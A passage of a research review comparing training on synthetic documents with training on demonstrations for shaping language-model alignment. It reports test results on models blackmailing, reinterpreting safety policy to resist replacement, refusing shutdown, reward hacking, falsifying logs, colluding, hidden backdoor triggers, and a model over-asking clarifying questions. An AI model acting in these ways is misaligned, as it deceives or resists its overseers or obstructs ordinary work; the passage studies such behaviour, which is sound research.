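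These savings count only the demonstrations and leave out the added documents. If an average chat has 500 tokens (an assumed figure), 80,000 chats contain 40 million tokens. A tenfold saving at that size would replace 36 million tokens of chats with 41 million tokens of documents, which would increase the total amount of text. It could still save money if good demonstrations cost more to write than documents. The experiment shows that adding documents to a given set of demonstrations helps, but not that a token of documents helps more than a token of demonstrations.

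With enough reasoning demonstrations, Qwen3 approached zero misalignment with or without the documents, so the test could no longer show a difference between the two. Documents might still have an advantage on a harder test, or their advantage might disappear whenever a model is trained on enough of these demonstrations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that documents might not add much to heavy training on reasoning. The scaling results come from a single training run for each condition, so the multiples are approximate.

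### Reasons or more rules?

Developers who write a model spec have to decide how much to explain. Anthropic expects explained rules to generalise better than unexplained ones. The opposing view is that values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, and that more detailed rules would cover more of those situations. Li and colleagues tested this by writing three specs with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules. The second explained the values behind each rule at length. The third split each rule into enough subrules to match the second spec's length.

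For each spec, the researchers trained Qwen models on documents and on demonstrations with written-out reasoning, using the same number of tokens. Adding either reasons or subrules to the bare rules reduced agentic misalignment.

Reasons had a clearer advantage over subrules against one particular failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful act. A model might argue, for instance, that its duty to prevent harm requires it to stop the company from replacing it. This is how often such arguments appeared:

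| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with added subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with added reasons | 2% | 0% |

The comparison between subrules and reasons is the better controlled of the two because those specs are the same length. The bare spec is shorter, so the same number of training tokens repeats its content more often. An improvement over bare rules could therefore come from the longer spec's extra text, whatever that text contains.

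Two other features of the experiment limit the result. The demonstrations, like the documents, followed the spec being tested, so the reasons could have influenced the model through the assistant's responses as well as through the documents. The experiment therefore compares kinds of spec, not the effect of statements with that of demonstrations. The test's subject also suited the explanations, since the spec's reasons concern self-preservation and the test gives the model a chance to preserve itself. Reasons would probably help less with an arbitrary procedure, such as the charter's tie-break on deferrals in the Dispatch experiments.

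### Four far tests for Gemini

Google DeepMind's experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, from June 2026, also compared the effects of documents about Gemini's good traits, such as blog posts and emails, with those of chats that showed the same traits. In the chats, a user asks for difficult advice and the assistant shows a trait in its answer, without referring to the team's list of traits. Each chat had only one question and one response. The team chose four tests that differed from this:

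- A model acts as a therapist while another model plays a client with delusions, who tries over many turns to have them confirmed.
- An agent has a strong incentive to meet a target by violating a constraint.
- An agent with access to emails faces a conflict with its goal or a threat to its autonomy.
- An auditing model receives one of the traits and tries to make Gemini violate it over five turns, changing its approach as it goes.

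Training on demonstrations, in the form of chats, improved results on all four tests, some mildly and others significantly. Training on documents improved most of the results, and often added to the effect of the chats. General abilities stayed about the same in the successful versions. On this evidence, demonstrations were more dependable than documents, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply generalised further from statements.

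The team also spent weeks without getting a positive result from documents. Its chats went through a careful process like Anthropic's, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a response and then rewrote it to fit the trait better. The team was trying to find a method that worked rather than run a matched comparison, so its documents may have been less well optimised than its chats.

One weakness of the chats was that they sometimes generalised too far. The team wrote chats in which the model asked for clarification when a request was unclear, to teach it to do the same. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Each chat was sensible on its own, but a model can fit a dataset full of clarifying questions by always asking one, unless other examples show it when not to. Documents can cause the same problem if nearly all of them describe a situation that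 calls for the trait.

Models also pick up habits of style from chats. Many responses in the training chats began by validating the user's feelings, and the team suspected that this made the model more willing to confirm delusions. When the team removed those chats and retrained the model, the share of its responses with such openings fell from 26% to 20%. Its score on the delusion test hardly changed, so the suspicion was probably wrong, but the model had picked up a pattern that didn't show in its safety score. Google DeepMind sees this as an advantage of documents, which can describe good conduct without showing the model how to format a reply.

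### Animal compassion and the problem of unequal text

*Alignment midtraining for animals* reports the largest published lead for documents over demonstrations, and shows how hard such a lead can be to interpret. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents and another on about 2,500 question-and-answer pairs. The documents included policy memos and research abstracts, and many claimed that empathy for animals comes naturally to an AI trained to be a helpful and honest assistant. In the pairs, a user asked about an animal and the assistant answered compassionately.

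The test had 26 questions, such as how a city could relocate a colony of foxes from a park. A language model graded each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether the answer considered the animals' interests and offered less harmful alternatives. The model trained on documents scored 77%, and the model trained on pairs scored 40%.

Both datasets had 2,500 examples, but the documents contained far more text. In the question-and-answer pairs, the researchers trained only on the answers, which averaged 74 tokens. By their count, the pairs provided 0.19 million relevant tokens and the documents 5.12 million, or 27 times as many. The larger figure is exactly 2,500 documents of 2,048 tokens each, which suggests that the researchers multiplied the number of documents by a length limit instead of counting tokens. Elsewhere, they give the size of the document dataset as about 3 million tokens,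 which would make the ratio 16. Matching even that lower figure would have taken about 40,000 question-and-answer pairs.

Length may have affected the scores in another way. A model that has learned to answer in 74 tokens has little room to mention the foxes' welfare, compare methods of moving them and admit uncertainty, so it will miss points on a checklist even if it cares about all of these things. What happened next fits this explanation. The researchers trained both models further on ordinary questions and answers that had nothing to do with animals:

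| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After 5,000 unrelated examples, the lead had shrunk to half a point and was no longer statistically significant. This was partly because the documents lost much of their effect, but also because the other model's score rose by 11 points, even though the training never mentioned animals. The researchers suspect that the two sets of chats differed in structure. If so, that model's original score of 40% partly reflected how it had learned to answer questions rather than its attitude to animals.

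The documents still had an effect after losing their lead over question-and-answer pairs. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a control model on documents about urban density, produced in the same way. After further training on about 5,000 unrelated examples, the model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% and the control scored 44.8%, so the documents' content still made a difference of about 11 points.

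The researchers list the differences in tokens, format and content among the limitations of their study. They also checked the effect of leading questions, which were common in the pairs. One, for example, asked whether yaks on organic farms were more likely to suffer "brutal and inhumane treatment". After the researchers reworded these questions neutrally, the documents still had a significant lead of 7 points. The leading questions therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the differences in text could still contribute. The test format should have favoured the model trained on questions, because the test also consisted of questions.

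A better-controlled comparison in the same paper used two sets of 5,400 documents about welfare. The training was identical, but only one set included the claim that AI assistants are compassionate. The model trained on that set became noticeably more compassionate towards animals. Because the format and number of examples were equal, this is better evidence that a statement about AI assistants affects how an assistant behaves. It doesn't show how the statement compares with a demonstration.

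### Narrow effects in practice

At the end of 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a less hopeful assessment than the company's May report. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

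This is a judgement by people who work with the models, not the result of comparing statements with demonstrations. It is compatible with the large improvements in May, because a method can nearly eliminate misconduct in three kinds of fictional scenario without changing behaviour in other situations. But by May, Kutasov and colleagues had applied their techniques, including constitution documents and explained demonstrations, to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Using both kinds of data has evidently not been enough to make good behaviour carry over reliably to new situations.

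## Whether the effect survives later training

Lindsey was writing about finished models. After training such a model on synthetic documents, its developers put it through supervised finetuning and a long period of reinforcement learning, much of it on mathematics and code. Most experiments with synthetic documents stop earlier, often after training on a small set of chats, so their results may not hold for a deployed model.

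The effect could survive later training or fade. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites work by Ji and colleagues, who found that further finetuning quickly erases behaviour from earlier finetuning, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust. Synthetic documents resemble pretraining text, so their effects might last as well. But the animal-compassion documents lost much of their effect after training on a few thousand unrelated chats. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, realistic later training stopped the models from overwriting tests.

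The effect of documents is the difference between a model trained on them and a model trained without them, so it can shrink in two ways. The model trained on the documents can get worse, which means the effect was fragile. The other model can also catch up, which means later training taught the same thing and the developer may not have needed the documents.

### Models that grew up on well-behaved AIs

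In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, about 1% of the data was machine-written documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in the other, and both sets explain why it avoided the alternative. For another model, the researchers added none of these documents and used a keyword list to remove most text about AI.

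The test consists of 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it adopt the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers took 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts on AI safety. They wrote the documents from those questions, with about 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned documents for each question. The main test therefore covers almost exactly what the documents describe.

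Before post-training, the aligned documents cut the rate of misaligned choices on these questions from 45% to 9%. On the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook and had no documents of their own, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the models had done more than memorise the right option for each scenario. But the textbook questions are still similar to the first set, because the same language model wrote both in the same format and both cover risks such as deception and power-seeking. The questions also measure only which of two actions a model picks, because models this small can't handle realistic agentic tasks.

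The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, which consisted of two passes through 2.15 million chats, followed by preference tuning. They also tried adding the documents at different times. This table gives the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions, with no system prompt in the last column:

| Documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
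| None, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Aligned, throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9% | 13% |
| Aligned, during midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Aligned, just after midtraining | 1% | 15% |
| Misaligned, throughout pretraining and midtraining | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned, during midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Misaligned, just after midtraining | 74% | 46% |

Post-training reduced the lead of the model trained on aligned documents throughout from about 36 points to 22. About 10 points of that drop came from the baseline improving, and the other 4 came from the aligned model getting slightly worse. The researchers attribute the aligned model's decline to a mismatch between their safety chats, which mostly taught the model to refuse dangerous requests from users, and the documents, which concerned an AI's own conduct.

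How much of the effect survived post-training depended on the prompt. With no system prompt, the lead was 22 points, or 61% of the original. When the system prompt included a statement that the model was an AI, as the questions for the base models had, the lead was 29 points, or 81% of the original.

In the same paper, Olmo 3 7B, a finished open model whose post-training recipe the researchers adapted, chose the misaligned option 15% of the time without being trained on any of the documents, close to the 13% of the best model in the table. The comparison isn't controlled, because Olmo 3 also had far more pretraining and a fuller post-training. Llama 2 7B scored 44%. Still, the Olmo 3 result suggests that better ordinary training could have closed much of the gap.

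### A late start looks better than it is

Before post-training, the documents had the largest effect when the models read them last. Aligned documents read just after midtraining brought the rate down to 1%. After post-training, that model's rate was 15%, slightly worse than that of the model that had read aligned documents throughout. A researcher who tested only before post-training would therefore have concluded that just after midtraining is the best time for aligned documents.

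The comparison mixes timing with quantity, because the models given documents throughout were trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of them and the others on about 500 million. This is mostly good news for developers, since starting late achieved 91% of the final benefit with an eleventh of the text. Adding the documents during midtraining achieved only about half of the benefit with no system prompt, but 81% with a system prompt instructing the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

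The model given misaligned documents throughout training ended up *less* misaligned than the baseline, at 27% against 35%. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But the result could be a fluke, because each model cost about $35,000 to train and there was only one per condition. This model had also behaved oddly before. Its misalignment fell sharply at the start of midtraining, although the proportion of misaligned documents in its training data had not changed. Models trained on misaligned documents only in the later stages stayed about 10 points above the baseline.

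The researchers also continued training the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, to see whether training unrelated to safety would undo the results. The misalignment rates hardly changed. In preliminary results, however, about a sixth as much extra training had returned two models without aligned documents to roughly their misalignment rates before post-training. The later result is based on more training, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the question as open.

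These results all concern questions close to the documents. The paper also includes a personality questionnaire about everyday situations, which are further from the documents. Before post-training, models trained on aligned documents showed less psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). Post-training removed most of the documents' effect on personality. So even in this experiment, the effect lasted much better on near questions than on distant ones.

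### The same documents before reasoning training

OpenAI repeated the experiment on a model similar to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, using some of the same documents. It trained one copy on aligned documents, another on misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide or amplify the documents' effect. The three copies ended up equally capable.

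On multiple-choice questions from the original study, the aligned copy scored highest and the misaligned copy lowest, as expected. All three copies scored much higher than the small models, and they differed less from one another than the small models did. The gap between the aligned and misaligned copies mostly disappeared on tests less similar to the documents.

On all seven chat tests, both copies trained on documents scored at least as well as the third copy, which was trained without them. They scored substantially better on a blackmail scenario and on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, where the copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs scored best. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that either set of documents may make alignment failures more salient to the model.

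The agentic results were also mixed. The aligned copy did best on tests of colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, and worst on a test that involved checking long documents. The three copies' average scores across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

The differences on the multiple-choice questions survived reinforcement learning, so it did not erase the documents' effect in general. On the chat tests, scores improved during reinforcement learning on everything except blackmail. The apparent loss of the effect is therefore at least partly because the copy without documents was learning to behave better anyway, even from training that contained no safety tasks.

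Defenders of alignment pretraining find some encouragement in these results. They point out that an effect lasted through heavy reinforcement learning in situations similar to those in the documents, and that the documents helped in chat, especially early in that training. The aligned copy also did better on some of the agentic tests that the documents addressed most directly. The documents took about three days to produce, for a narrow experimental question, so better ones might do more. Defenders accept, however, that carrying behaviour over from descriptions to agentic tasks seems harder.

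The point about quality is reasonable, and nobody has tested it on this model. The improvement in chat is a weaker defence. If documents about badly behaved AIs help as much as documents about well-behaved ones, the model can't simply be copying the conduct they describe. The agentic successes would be more convincing if someone had predicted them, because with several tests and three copies, the aligned copy was likely to come first on a few by chance.

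### Four starting points at Anthropic

Anthropic obtained a more favourable result with different documents. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model, Anthropic's name for its smaller models, and followed them through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions differed in their earlier training:

- ordinary chats and agentic tasks, mainly mathematics and coding, with no documents
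- documents about Claude's constitution, then the same ordinary data
- documents about the constitution, then good demonstrations of harmless behaviour
- documents about the constitution, then chats in which the assistant answers questions about its values and beliefs

The researchers tested the models throughout reinforcement learning on agentic misalignment, questions about the constitution, and a light version of their automated alignment assessment. The baseline improved, but the advantage from the documents and the better chats persisted. The agentic scenarios were again unlike the documents, so the effect of documents can last even on questions that don't resemble them.

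Only the comparison between the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents. The other versions also had better chats, and no version had those chats without the documents, so a good deal of their lead could come from demonstrations.

Kutasov and colleagues also write that the documents' effect "interacts positively with RL", which is a stronger claim than that the effect persists. Showing this would require evidence that the same reinforcement learning improves a model trained on the documents more than it improves the baseline. A better final model is not enough, because the documents and the reinforcement learning could each add a separate improvement.

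The reinforcement learning tasks rewarded the kind of conduct that the constitution describes, so the documents and the rewards encouraged the same behaviour. Unlike OpenAI's experiment, this one didn't test whether the documents' effect would last through a long period of training on mathematics and code alone. Anthropic's recent production models had both such documents and much more later training, but too much else changed between them to isolate the documents' effect. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it.

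### Rewards that fit two rules

In Dispatch, where a clerk can assign crews by a charter or by price, Baines and colleagues replaced the ambiguous demonstrations with reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases. A model could earn the full reward by following either rule.

This test required a model that can reason in writing, so the researchers used a shortcut called grafting. They trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on charter documents, calculated how much each parameter had changed, and added those changes to Google's finished assistant version. They made a control the same way, using unrelated text.

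After ordinary finetuning on ambiguous demonstrations, the model with charter documents chose the charter's crew in 40% of test cases and the control model did so in 20%, according to the full results table, although the paper's text gives the difference as 34%. After reinforcement learning without visible reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew.

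With visible reasoning, the charter model began with a moderate lead over the control, and 256 steps of reinforcement learning reduced that lead slightly. In its reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. It had retained its knowledge of the charter better than its tendency to follow it, though Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

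The model's initial preference may explain some of this. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already tends to do, and here the rewards did not favour the charter. Before any training on the task, the grafted model chose the cheapest crew in 32% of test cases and the charter's crew in 26%. All the other charter models with at least 12 billion parameters chose the charter's crew more often at this stage, usually by about two to one. Reinforcement learning might have strengthened the charter in one of those models, but nobody has tried it. The control was also trained on only 50 million tokens, compared with 190 million for the charter model, so their documents differed in quantity as well as content.

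Python 4, the invented programming language, gave a more hopeful result. Baines and colleagues grafted a larger Gemma model, which at first could not solve any Python 4 problems, and finetuned it on 512 examples. They then used reinforcement learning in which the model could run its code. Its use of the rules that appeared only in the documents rose to about 20%, whereas it had fallen during supervised finetuning in the earlier runs. They think the low starting point may be part of the reason, since the model's use of these rules had little room to fall. Use of the rules with demonstrations reached over 70%, so the documents still had much less effect than the demonstrations.

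### When training rewards bad advice

Documents can also affect what a model learns from rewards for bad behaviour. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward unsafe answers to about 15,400 questions. During this training, the system prompt placed the conversation in a special mode, named by an invented term that the models had learned in midtraining. They then tested the models under a system prompt without that term.

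The midtraining confined the bad behaviour about as well as the simpler method of changing the training prompts. This is good evidence that documents can influence how a model generalises from later reinforcement learning, even when that training rewards misconduct. However, the prompts reminded the model of the special mode throughout training, and documents about a model's general character have to work without such a reminder.

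### Why the results disagree

The four main experiments differ in almost everything that might matter:

| | Documents | Later training | Farthest test | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Scenarios in which various AIs act well or badly | General chats and preference tuning | Personality questionnaire | Large on near questions, mostly gone on personality |
| OpenAI | The same scenarios | Reasoning training without safety tasks | Agentic tests | Clear on near questions, absent in the agentic average |
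| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Agentic misalignment and a broad audit | Lead preserved |
| Baines and colleagues | A charter for dispatch clerks | Reinforcement learning that fits two rules | Cases where the rules disagree | 8 points without visible reasoning |

Much of the apparent conflict between the first two rows comes from differences in how similar the tests were to the documents. Both teams found a lasting effect on questions close to the documents and little effect on tests far from them. The reported fall from 45% to 9% and the reported failure on agentic tests can therefore both be accurate.

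But distance can't explain Anthropic's result, because its agentic tests were also far from the documents. One possible explanation is the content of the documents, since only Anthropic's described the assistant being trained. A model trained on scenarios about many different AIs could learn how those AIs behave without applying it to its own work. The comparison isn't simply between principles and stories. Stories about good AIs helped Claude, but they did much worse than the scenario documents in the small models of *Alignment Pretraining*, perhaps because most of their text was about plot and setting.

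Later rewards are another possible explanation, and probably at least as important. Anthropic rewarded harmless conduct, OpenAI rewarded correct answers, and Dispatch rewarded two rules equally. The documents did best on far tests when the rewards supported them. Persistence that depends on this support would be less impressive than "survives reinforcement learning" suggests, because a developer can't always make sure that the rewards agree with the constitution. The success with unsafe advice shows that agreement isn't always necessary, at least when the training prompts contain a cue for the model.

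No team has varied the documents and the rewards independently in the same model. Four runs, pairing each type of document (constitution or scenario) with each type of later training (harmlessness or reasoning), would do much to separate their effects. Two more runs without documents, one for each type of later training, would show whether that training had reduced the documents' effect or raised the baseline to the same level.

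The two companies' results overlap on one test. OpenAI's blackmail test is lightly adapted from Anthropic's scenario, and on it the copy trained on aligned documents did better than the other two. It was also the only chat test on which OpenAI's models did not improve during reinforcement learning. The benefit of the documents may therefore last longest where later training teaches the model nothing about how to behave, although a single scenario is weak evidence.

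## How statements could change behaviour

Documents about Claude's constitution reduced blackmail in scenarios they never described, whereas documents about the dispatch charter often failed to make models follow clauses they stated outright. Knowing what training on a statement does inside a model might help developers predict which result they will get. There are at least five explanations, and no experiment has decided between them:

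| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent recall: the prompt makes the model retrieve the statement, which it applies without writing it down | Blocking retrieval inside the model stops the behaviour | The behaviour continues after the model has lost the statement |
| Inference during training: training works out what follows from the statement and stores the results | The behaviour outlasts a correction to the statement | The model misses simple consequences that it can draw when the statement is in the prompt |
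| Constant direction: training adds much the same push to the model's internal activity, whatever the input | One fixed vector reproduces the effect | Statements change behaviour in opposite ways for different names or topics |
| Changed expectations: documents alter what the model predicts AI characters will do | The effect depends on which character the model is playing | The effect is just as strong when the character is human |
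| Salience: documents make a topic more prominent, whichever way they lean | Opposite documents move behaviour the same way | Opposite documents move behaviour in opposite ways |

Several of these could be true at once. For example, an expectation that AIs behave well could be implemented as a constant direction.

### Recall or inference during training

Meinke and Evans thought the simplest possibility was that a model memorises statements and recalls them at an intermediate layer, partway through computing its answer. They did not distinguish this silent recall from inference during training.

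A model might read, in separate documents, that the company Latent released Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. Under silent recall, the model combines the two facts when a user addresses Latent's assistant. Under inference during training, its parameters already link Latent's assistant to German. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could briefly train the model on a correction, such as that Latent released a different chatbot. If the model could repeat the correction but still answered in German, it would probably be using a stored conclusion. If it stopped answering in German, the result would be harder to interpret, because training on the correction could have updated the conclusion too.

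The reversal curse is evidence against the idea that models generally learn the consequences of statements they are trained on. Models finetuned on the statement that a certain person directed a film could not answer "who directed it?", though hardly any consequence is simpler. Lampinen and colleagues also improved finetuning by adding explicit statements of the consequences to the data, which should have been unnecessary if the models had already learned them.

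Training may instead store associations between concepts, which can be useful but needn't follow from the statements. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and argue that a single mechanism produces both correct and false inferences from new facts. The models learn to associate concepts from few examples, whether or not one causes the other. A model trained on text about several beekeepers in one town might therefore predict that a new resident keeps bees.

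### Code that a model has only read

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested whether models can carry out procedures they have only read. They first trained models on the code of 100 small invented functions with worked examples of running them, then on the code of another 100 functions without examples. Qwen3-14B gave the right output 37% of the time when asked to run functions from the second group. Either stage alone led to little or no success, so the models had to learn how code of this kind relates to behaviour before they could run functions whose code they had only read.

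After that preparation, training a model on one function's code worked about as well as training it on up to 100 examples of running the function. Code also helped with unfamiliar inputs in a test with invented ciphers. When Cook and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples that mostly used a few letter shifts, it was less accurate on other shifts. Training on the ciphers' code made its accuracy more even, and combining the code with the skewed examples worked best. This is some of the clearest evidence that a statement can generalise further than demonstrations, though only in a model already trained to use such statements.

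Cook and colleagues describe the instructions as "compiled" into the model's parameters, which suggests inference during training, but a model could give the same answers by recalling the code and running it without writing out the steps. Some of the computation must happen when the model is prompted, because it could hardly have stored an output for every possible input. Models did better when they could write out their reasoning, but the larger ones could evaluate some functions without doing so.

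In the reverse order, models read all the code first and then practised running half of the functions, which improved their performance on the other half too. The models could not yet run any of the functions when they read the code, so they are unlikely to have worked out the functions' behaviour at that stage. This result favours recall, unless the later practice converted the stored code into a procedure.

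### A vector that can replace finetuning

At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that researchers add to the activations:

$$h' = h + v$$

Here *h* is the original list and *v* is the steering vector. If *v* represents caution, adding it tends to make the model's responses more cautious. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, investigated whether finetuning does much the same thing. They used Gemma 3 12B and four tasks from earlier research:

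- Risky or safe choices. The model learns to choose consistently between a risky and a safe option, and the test is whether it describes itself as risky or safe.
- A hidden trigger. The model makes risky choices only when a trigger is present, and must report that it has such a trigger.
- Locations. The model learns distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and must identify the city and answer questions about it.
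- Functions. The model learns the outputs of a function with a meaningless name, and must describe the function.

They proceeded in four steps:

1. They finetuned the model with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Except in the trigger task, an add-on in one well-chosen layer did at least as well as add-ons in every layer.
2. They recorded what the add-on contributed at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. It could have contributed a different vector at each token, but nearly all of the vectors lay along the same line.
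3. They extracted a single vector from these contributions and used it in place of the add-on. It reproduced some of the generalisation, but less reliably. When they translated the vector for safe choices into words, the closest matches included "cautious" and "lowering", though also "clarinet".
4. They trained steering vectors directly, without LoRA. Outside the trigger task, these did as well as the add-ons or better.

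Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk and uses those representations for many purposes. Training on risky choices activates the representation of risk, which also changes how the model describes itself. The model can therefore generalise widely without a chain of inferences.

The evidence for a *constant* direction is weaker than it first appears. The comparison in step 2 left out the vectors' signs, so the add-on could have pushed towards caution at one token and away from it at another. For locations and functions, the researchers added the directly trained vectors only at the codename, which is more like giving a name a meaning than shifting the whole model. Different training runs also produced vectors that worked but pointed in quite different directions, so it is hard to say that training finds the model's own representation of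 a city or function.

In the trigger task, the model learned to make risky choices only when the trigger was present, but it did worse than the original model at reporting the trigger. The add-on failed too, so this doesn't show a limit specific to steering vectors. The experiment also showed that adding the same vector to every prompt can produce behaviour that depends on the prompt, apparently by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to.

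The most important limitation is that all four tasks trained the model on choices, distances or outputs rather than declarative statements. Extending the explanation to documents requires further evidence.

### What document training leaves behind

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 narrowly finetuned models with those of their originals on the first few tokens of unrelated web pages. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The average difference in activations between a finetuned model and its original reflected the topic of the finetuning data. When the researchers amplified this difference in a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced text about a "Cake Baking Method".

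Training on documents can add a constant direction, but in these cases it seems to encode the topic more than any particular claim. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the direction, though in some cases the model then learned less well what the training was meant to teach. Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal number of web pages, and their models still came to believe most of the implanted facts. So a model can probably believe a statement without a strong constant direction.

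A constant vector also can't easily explain the results of Meinke and Evans, because their balanced design would have cancelled out a constant push towards advice. A vector that appeared only at particular words could still produce the effect. The chatbot descriptions are hard to explain with a constant vector for a similar reason, since a single push towards German would not make another chatbot give antonyms. After reinforcement learning, however, the model trained on descriptions of Pangolin tended to answer in German under other names too, which looks much more like the effect of a constant vector.

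### The same scenario under another name

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated their agentic misalignment scenarios as the openings of dramatic stories and behaved as it expected an AI character in such a story to behave. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in their sabotage test when the AI had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

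The name swap alone doesn't show that documents created the model's expectations about other characters. Safety training may have made the name "Claude" a cue for good behaviour, just as a mention of fishing became a cue for bad behaviour in the poisoned-recipe experiment.

In a more direct test, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, followed by ordinary chats. This model misbehaved less than one trained only on the chats. The stories may have changed its expectations about AIs, but they also showed good conduct and made ethical questions more prominent, which could also explain the result. Repeating the name swap after training on different documents would help separate these explanations. If expectations matter, stories about AIs in general should reduce misbehaviour whatever the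 model is called, while documents about Claude should do so mainly when it is called Claude. Training on stories about equally principled humans would test whether the characters need to be AIs.

### Topic or message

Salience would explain why OpenAI's documents about badly behaved AIs improved some chat results. Experiments with opposite sets of documents can estimate how large such an effect is. Let *B* be the baseline rate of a behaviour, *P* the rate after documents that promote it and *A* the rate after documents that argue against it:

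$$\text{shared effect} = \frac{P + A}{2} - B \qquad \text{directional effect} = \frac{P - A}{2}$$

In the largest model tested by Hu and colleagues, the rate of reward hacking was 4.7% at baseline, 9.1% after training on documents that described Claude as reward hacking, and 3.5% after training on documents that described the opposite. The shared effect, which is the average change from baseline across the two sets, is 1.6 percentage points. The directional effect, which is half the difference between the two sets, is 2.8 points. For reasoning about reward, the shared effect is larger than the directional effect, at 4.25 points compared with 2.55. Both sets of documents apparently made the model reason about reward more, but what they claimed about Claude had a larger effect on how often it reward hacked.

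This calculation probably overstates salience. A rate that starts at 4.7% has much more room to rise than to fall, which inflates the shared effect. The two sets of documents also differed in size, and if one set was stronger than the other, that would inflate the shared effect too.

### Tracing outputs back to documents

Some researchers work in the other direction, starting from a model's output and looking for the training text responsible. Retraining the model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so they estimate the result with influence functions:

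$$\text{influence}(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

*L* is the model's prediction error, *z* is a training document and *q* is the output. The two gradients (∇*L*) measure how small changes to the parameters would affect the error on each text, and *H* describes how the parameters interact across the training data. A high score means removing the document should make the output less likely.

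*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one output, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In an 810-million-parameter model, the training passages that most influenced this output merely shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which an AI called Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay. Grosse and colleagues conclude that such role-play comes from imitating examples or descriptions of similar behaviour, not from sophisticated planning. This supports the idea that models draw on expectations about AI characters, although the Hal scene is closer to a demonstration than to a statement.

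They also found that a training passage's influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases from the response came before those from the prompt. This fits silent recall if a prompt can retrieve only what followed similar words in training.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the method to compare factual questions with simple mathematical ones. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Answers to the factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers often showed how to solve that type of problem, and a document that helped with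 one slope calculation tended to help with others.

Mathematical reasoning seems to draw more on documents about procedures than on documents that state the answer. These procedural documents can be declarative statements, such as a page that gives the formula for a slope, or demonstrations, such as a page of worked calculations. Ruis and colleagues found both kinds but did not compare their effects. They also examined only a sample of the pretraining data and did not study finetuning.

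*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for text in the prompt, with reasoning models gaining more from procedural guidance than from facts. If the pattern also holds for behaviour, a document explaining how Claude weighs a user's wishes against possible harm should change Claude's behaviour more than one stating that Claude is caring. Google DeepMind's results with its revised documents, which linked each trait to an action and a reason, are consistent with this, but the team changed too many things at once to test it.

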